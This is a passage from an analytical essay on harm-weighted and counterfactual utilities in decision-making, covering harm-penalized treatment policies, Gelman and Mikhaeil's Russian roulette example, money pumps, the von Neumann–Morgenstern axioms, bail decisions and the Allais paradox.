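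Later harms also count for less. With the discount used in the experiments, a harm ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as one now, so a policy can lower its total discounted harm by postponing harm. Li and colleagues show that their policy also maximizes the total outcome under a ceiling on total discounted harm. This ceiling is harder to interpret than one on the share of people harmed, because the same person can be counted at every step.

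### What happens as the penalty grows

In the simpler of two simulations, raising β at first reduced harm with little drop in utility, but raising it further didn't help. Harm in this table is the average size of the loss, not the share of people harmed.

| Policy | Total outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.30 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.26 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.06 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.043 |
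| β = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.043 |
| Historical policy | 1.25 | 0.133 |

The smallest penalty reduced harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. As the penalty rose above 0.5, the outcome kept falling but harm fell no further, and at 0.9 the outcome was worse than under the historical policy. The paper's main comparison for this simulation is labeled β = 0.5, but its figures match the row for 0.1, so readers could easily think that a large penalty barely lowers the outcome.

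Avoiding harm probably doesn't require the loss in outcome seen at high β. In this simulation, treatment lowers the immediate outcome of everyone whose state is above zero and of nobody whose state is below zero. A rule that treats only below zero would harm no one, and its expected outcome at each step would never fall below 0.3. That should beat the historical policy if states start near zero. An exact solution to the penalized problem would have at least as good an outcome as this harmless rule at any β, so the learned policies must fall short of the exact solution. The floor of 0.043 on average harm may also be an artefact, since the printed formula leaves out which action the policy chose.

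The simulation therefore has no hidden strata. The policy without a penalty probably harms people at one step because treatment improves their state at the next. So the simulation tests how the penalty handles delayed benefits, but not whether it can protect people when an average hides the harm to them.

Li and colleagues also use data on HIV treatment, which they call real-world, although the 8,916 patients are synthetic. There are four possible drug combinations over 60 months. At ρ = 0, the results were:

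| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| β = 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |
| Historical policy | 3.35 | 38.3% |

The reported reduction in harm is about 70% for β above 3, ranging from 58% to 76% across the three values of ρ tested. These percentages may not compare like with like, because the harm rate of the unpenalized policy is reported as 26.8% at every ρ, although the formula makes it depend on ρ.

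What the penalty encourages depends on the reference action. This can be a fixed action or whatever an existing policy would do, and Li and colleagues suggest ordering actions in advance by severity or cost. In the HIV study, the reference is one of the four drug combinations, which Li and colleagues chose without giving a clinical reason. A high β therefore pushes the policy towards that combination, not towards leaving patients untreated.

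## When the objective rejects the option with better odds

Anyone who weights harm heavily enough withholds treatment 2, the drug with the fatal allergy, even though it saves more people than it kills. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, simplify that kind of refusal to a game of chance. A player who has to play Russian roulette is holding a revolver with a bullet in one of its six chambers, and may switch to a revolver with a bullet in one of seven.

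Switching lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. Gelman and Mikhaeil assume that the result with one gun is independent of the result with the other, which gives these numbers for 42 players:

| | Would live with six chambers | Would die with six chambers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with seven chambers | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Dies with seven chambers | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 35 | 7 | 42 |

Switching saves six players and kills five who would have lived. If a rescue counts +1 and a killing −2, switching scores 6 − 10 = −4, so under this objective the player should keep the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this "makes no sense". The result is the same whenever a killing counts more than 1.2 times as much as a rescue, so the weights don't have to be extreme.

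When the two results are independent, switching is worthwhile only if it reduces the odds of dying by a factor of at least the weight ratio. The odds of dying are 1 to 5 with six chambers and 1 to 6 with seven. A player with a weight ratio of 2 needs odds of 1 to 10 or lower, so they refuse to switch to any gun with fewer than eleven chambers.

Now suppose the player starts with the seven-chamber gun, which becomes the default. Switching to six chambers saves five players and kills six, for a total of 5 − 12 = −7, so the player keeps the seven-chamber gun. Two players with the same values and the same choice of guns therefore face different risks only because they started with different guns.

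The default's advantage is larger than this example suggests. If the first player is offered an identical six-chamber gun, swapping saves five of every 36 players and kills five others. With a ratio of 2, the swap scores 5 − 10 = −5, so the player would pay to avoid it. The player would also pay to avoid spinning the cylinder of the original gun again.

### The link between the two guns

The figure of five deaths from switching depends on the independence assumption. Suppose a computer controls both guns by drawing one random number between 0 and 1. The six-chamber gun kills if the number is below 1/6, and the seven-chamber gun kills if it is below 1/7. Each gun is as dangerous as before, but nobody who would survive the six-chamber gun would die with the seven-chamber gun. At the other extreme, the two guns might never kill the same player.

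| Per 42 players | Same luck | Independent | Opposite luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by switching | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Killed by switching | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Live either way | 35 | 30 | 29 |
| Die either way | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest weight ratio at which the player switches | No limit | 1.2 | 1.17 |

If the same luck decides the outcome for both guns, the player switches at any weight ratio. Independent outcomes are close to the worst case for switching. A player who didn't know how the outcomes were linked would switch at ratios up to 1.17 if they maximized the worst-case gain over never switching, or up to 1.33 if they minimized the maximum regret. At a ratio of 2, this player also keeps the six-chamber gun under either rule.

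Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, defends the independence assumption for causal models that include every cause of an outcome and contain only variables that stand for something real. If chance still plays a part in such a model, what happened has no bearing on what would have happened under the other choice. A player who dies with the seven-chamber gun would have had a 5/6 chance of living with the six-chamber gun, so five of the six players who die would have lived. Beckers finds the same assumption in earlier work by Dawid, by Robins and Greenland, and by others who considered counterfactuals in a world with real chance.

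This fits two guns with separate, truly random spins. It also fits the computer, because the number the computer draws is a cause of both results, so a complete model would have to include it. But it doesn't help a hospital much, because medical records leave out many causes of survival that would link a patient's outcomes on two drugs. Beckers acknowledges that completeness may be very hard to establish in practice, and gives computer programs and manufacturing processes as cases where it can be established.

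Beckers also describes independence as an artefact of how the model represents chance. The assumption is meant to make outcomes that didn't happen irrelevant, but in the roulette case the refusal depends entirely on five deaths that the assumption creates. If there is no fact about what an unfired gun would have done, it is hard to see why those deaths should get double weight.

### Weighing risks instead of outcomes

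Gelman and Mikhaeil consider two ways to avoid the result. The first is to use an ordinary utility, which depends only on whether the player lives. They think this is too easy because it drops the concern about harm that motivated the asymmetry.

The other is to replace fixed potential outcomes with stochastic ones. On this view, a player has only a chance of survival with either gun, not a settled result. The analyst calculates that chance for each player before applying the weights. Switching raises every player's chance from 35/42 to 36/42, so there is no harm to weight, and the player switches. With a weight of 0.5 on gains and 1 on losses, again a ratio of 2, switching scores +1/84 under stochastic outcomes and −1/21 under fixed ones.

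They then give a medical case with the same numbers but a different answer. A snakebite is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails only for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails only for the 1/7 with another, unrelated condition. The result depends on the patient's genes, so Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the outcomes fixed. At a ratio of 2, the doctor stays with the old antidote, and seven patients in 42 die instead of six.

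They count it as an advantage that one utility can treat the two cases differently, on the grounds that switching guns doesn't harm any identifiable person. But nobody in the snakebite case knows the patient's genes, so the doctor can't identify the people who would be harmed there either. From the patient's point of view, the new antidote improves the chance of survival by exactly as much as the seven-chamber gun does. So if it makes no sense for a player who wants to live to refuse the gun, it shouldn't make sense for such a patient to refuse the antidote.

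The distinction can also be hard to draw. In another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it could instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. Each customer's outcome under either option is fixed, and the two outcomes are independent by arithmetic. In any 42 consecutive numbers, switching keeps six customers the company would have lost and loses five it would have kept. Yet divisibility is unrelated to anything relevant about the customers, so Gelman and Mikhaeil say it could make sense to treat the losses as chance.

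They call this dependence on the model "a feature rather than a bug", because people must then state what they count as harm. That is useful, but it adds a choice beyond those of the default and the weight, so two analysts could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether switching harms anyone.

The stochastic approach is most convincing when chance and lasting differences between people both matter. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe two types of headache patients: those with migraines that don't respond to the current treatment, and those whose headaches sometimes do. A new treatment helps some migraine patients but works less well for the other patients. Suppose half the patients have migraines, and the new treatment raises their chance of relief from 0 to 40% while lowering everyone else's from 80% to 60%. If the hospital has to give everyone the same treatment, it accepts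 the new one up to a weight ratio of 2, because one half gains 40 points and the other half loses 20. With fixed, independent outcomes, it would accept the new treatment only up to about 1.6, because some of the bad luck within each type would count as harm.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki object that there is no unique way to extend the values from fixed outcomes to risks. The values for people who certainly live or certainly die don't determine how to value a 5/6 chance of living, so an analyst has to choose a formula. One formula that agrees with all the original values favours the seven-chamber gun. Another, which multiplies the chances together, also agrees with them but again scores switching at −1/21.

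They also argue that the remedy removes the asymmetry, since the player now chooses the gun with the higher chance of survival. This is true for the guns, where everyone faces the same risks. In the headache example, though, the weight still affects the decision, because one type of patient gains and the other loses. If the hospital could tell the two types apart, it would give the new treatment only to patients with migraines and harm nobody. But this is difficult, and if the hospital can't do it, its data may not show how the gains and losses are distributed.

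### Paying to go round in a circle

Gelman and Mikhaeil also make a broader criticism, which is that utilities of this kind violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. There are four of these conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- completeness, so that a person can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- independence, so that mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't reverse the preference between them;
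- continuity, so that a small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a strict preference.

Their illustration compares two ways of having a 60% chance of winning $100. Option A is a single draw. Option B has a 50% chance of paying $100 and otherwise leads to a second draw with a 20% chance of $100. Suppose a person takes 10% off the value of any lottery because it is uncertain. If $100 is valued at 1, option A is worth 0.54 and option B is worth 0.531, because the person discounts the second draw twice. The axioms require equal values, since the chance of winning is the same. But this person dislikes repeated uncertainty, which is different from weighting harm, so the illustration doesn't show that harm weights have the same fault.

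Gelman and Mikhaeil expect any incoherent decision rule to lead to absurd results in some situation, such as a "money pump". In a money pump, a person pays to make a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together lead back to the starting point. The roulette case isn't a money pump, because a player with a ratio of 2 refuses to switch in either direction, so nobody can charge them for switching.

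Sawant and Stensrud come closer with their circular ranking of tuberculosis treatments. Each option has two possible results, with scores from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death: score 1, probability 1/6 | Latent tuberculosis: score 4, probability 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis: score 2, probability 1/2 | Cure with side effects: score 5, probability 1/2 |
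| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis: score 3, probability 5/6 | Cure without side effects: score 6, probability 1/6 |

Suppose the results under different options are independent, and count how many of 36 patients each swap would help or harm:

| Swap | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 21 | 15 |
| Strong to weak antibiotics | 21 | 15 |
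| Weak antibiotics to no treatment | 25 | 11 |

In the first swap, for example, 21 patients are better off, because strong antibiotics cure 18 and leave three with drug-resistant tuberculosis who would otherwise die. Each swap helps more people than it harms, yet three swaps return everyone to no treatment. Someone who judged each swap by these counts would pay a fee each time and end up where they started.

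Sawant and Stensrud don't need to assume independence, because their bounds hold for any dependence between the results. The first two swaps become exact ties only if that dependence is as negative as possible.

A heavier weight on harm makes this pump harder to run. In the independent case, a patient whose ratio of harm weight to benefit weight is above 21/15, or 1.4, refuses the first swap. Sawant and Stensrud show that if the link is unknown, a ratio above 2 guarantees that the patient refuses it.

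The money pump also depends on counting how many people gain or lose while ignoring how much. Under the harm-penalized utility of Richens and colleagues, which measures amounts, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility. A person who accepts a swap only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm multiplied by a ratio of 1 or more therefore gains expected utility with every swap. A series of gains can't lead back to the starting option, so this person can't be money-pumped, even if the default changes with each swap. All three tuberculosis options have the same average score, so with any λ above zero the patient keeps whichever one they already have.

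If harms instead count less than benefits, the money pump works even on the roulette player. At a ratio of 0.5, switching from six chambers to seven scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, and switching back scores 5 − 3 = 2. If the default is always the gun in hand, this player would pay to swap in both directions indefinitely. Harm-averse players avoid this only because they keep the gun they have.

Sawant and Stensrud recommend expected utility, which gives each option one score and so can't produce a cycle. They point out that the ranking of options still depends on how someone values the results. If the six results are valued at 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 from worst to best, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. Valuing the same six results in the same order at 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverses the whole ranking.

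### When the axioms hold

The proof by Koch, Imai and Strzalecki that harm-weighted utilities satisfy all four axioms depends on how outcomes are defined. Gelman and Mikhaeil give the game two outcomes, living and dying. A player who cares about harm divides dying with the seven-chamber gun into two outcomes, and dying when the other gun would have spared the player is worse than dying when it would also have killed them. If each outcome includes what would have happened with every option, the harm-weighted utility assigns a number to each outcome, and its average satisfies the axioms by direct application of the original theorem, as any expected utility does.

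So both sides can be right, because the axioms can fail when the only outcomes are life and death but hold on the longer list of outcomes. Whether someone's preferences are contradictory depends on which differences between outcomes that person is allowed to care about.

The same distinction applies to the tuberculosis cycle. Choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment is a different item from choosing them over weak antibiotics, because the patient's alternative outcome is different. The three pairs of options therefore produce six items to rank instead of three. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki show that these six items have a consistent order, so the longer list does not violate transitivity.

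This answers the logical objection, but the consistent order of six items doesn't stop a patient from paying for three swaps and ending up back with no treatment. The theorem applies to a single fixed utility, and the patient changes the baseline with each trade. For utilities that treat the two options in a pair alike, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki prove that pairwise choice is guaranteed to be transitive only if the utility ranks the options as an ordinary utility would.

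Their solution for a choice among three treatments is to score each one with a single utility that considers all three potential outcomes. This always produces a transitive ranking, but the choice between two options can then depend on a third that isn't available. In their example, option a always succeeds, option b succeeds half the time, and choosing a earns credit only when option c would have failed. If c succeeds 25% of the time, a scores 0.75 and beats b, which scores 0.5. If c succeeds 75% of the time, a scores only 0.25 and loses to b. The harm-penalized utility with a fixed default avoids this, because each option's score depends only on its own outcome and the default's.

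The stochastic remedy does less well on the longer list because it violates the independence axiom, at least in the form that Koch, Imai and Strzalecki analyse. In that form, switching scores 0.5 if it raises the survival rate and 0 if it lowers it. (The penalty for harm appears as credit for not switching.) Switching therefore scores 0.5 in a population where it saves everyone and 0 in one where it kills everyone. In a combined population, with 40% of people from the first and 60% from the second, switching lowers overall survival. It still scores 0, although it saves two fifths of the people instead of none. The independence axiom requires the combined population to score higher than the second one alone.

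### A bail hearing and a pair of lotteries

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki also argue that refusing better odds can be reasonable outside Russian roulette. Besides the doctor who stays with standard care, they describe a judge who can release an arrestee or require cash bail, which may lead to detention. They reuse the odds from the Russian roulette example, so 86% of arrestees avoid rearrest under cash bail and 83% if released. If an arrestee's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of arrestees and causes it for 12%.

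They think a judge could reasonably choose release, because harm from coercion by the state may matter more than the crimes it prevents. Many people would probably agree, but the example only weakly supports a counterfactual utility. Bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or go to jail, whether or not it changes their behaviour, and an ordinary utility can include that burden. If the burden outweighs a reduction in rearrest of 2.4 percentage points, the difference between the two exact rates, the judge releases the arrestee without giving extra weight to harm. To test the asymmetry, the example would need a form of bail that placed no burden on the arrestee, and release would then be much harder to defend.

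The 12% is doubtful too. Whether someone is rearrested probably depends on circumstances that are much the same with or without bail. If those circumstances affect both outcomes in the same direction, bail causes fewer rearrests than independence implies, and none if the two outcomes are perfectly linked. A judge who wanted to avoid harming people would then have much less reason to choose release.

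Their other example concerns the choices people actually make. In the Allais paradox, as tested by Kahneman and Tversky in 1979, people choose between two lotteries in each of two experiments:

| | Larger prize | Smaller prize | Most people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain | $3,000 |
| Second experiment | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |

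The second experiment is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. If people cared only about the money they received, dividing both chances by the same number would not change which lottery they preferred. No values for $3,000 and $4,000 can explain both choices.

Regret can. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki use a formula from a 1982 paper by Bell, in which the utility of a choice is

money received + 1 − e^(−kr)

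where r is how much more the chosen lottery paid than the other one, and k controls the strength of regret. Missing out on a sum hurts more than gaining the same sum over the alternative pleases, and the pain rises steeply with the amount. In the first experiment, a person who gambles and loses has given up a certain $3,000. In the second, choosing the smaller prize can mean missing the full $4,000. If the lotteries are independent, the formula matches both choices when k is 0.003 or more.

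At k = 0.003, however, the regret from missing $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. Even at the smallest k that fits both choices, it is as bad as losing around $10,500. The formula also depends on how the lotteries are linked. Suppose a single draw with a 25% chance of success decided whether both second-round lotteries went ahead on the terms of the first experiment. Regret would then favour the $3,000 in both experiments. The example shows that preferences about what might have been can explain choices that ordinary utility can't. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki present it as a description of behaviour, and it isn't evidence that people are right to choose this way.

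### What coherence settles

The axioms exclude very little. A player who gives death a value of 1 and survival a value of 0 satisfies all of them and always picks the more dangerous gun. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki accept this freedom, and think a statistician's task is to work out which decision is best for a given utility. On that view, the theorem successfully defends weighting harm against the charge of self-contradiction. It isn't an argument for weighting harm, and it doesn't establish which default a hospital should use or how two outcomes are linked.

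Their paper also traces the disagreement between the two sides to a fifth axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. Adding this axiom is enough to turn a harm-weighted utility into an ordinary one. It requires a person to be indifferent between two situations with the same action and the same chances of each actual result, whatever would have happened under other actions.

Suppose the roulette player can switch from the six-chamber gun to either of two seven-chamber guns. The first uses the same random number as the six-chamber gun, and the second uses an independent one. Both kill one player in seven, so anyone who accepts this axiom is indifferent between them and would switch to either. A player with a weight ratio of 2 would switch to the first but refuse the second. That preference is coherent, but a player who only wants to survive has no reason to share it.
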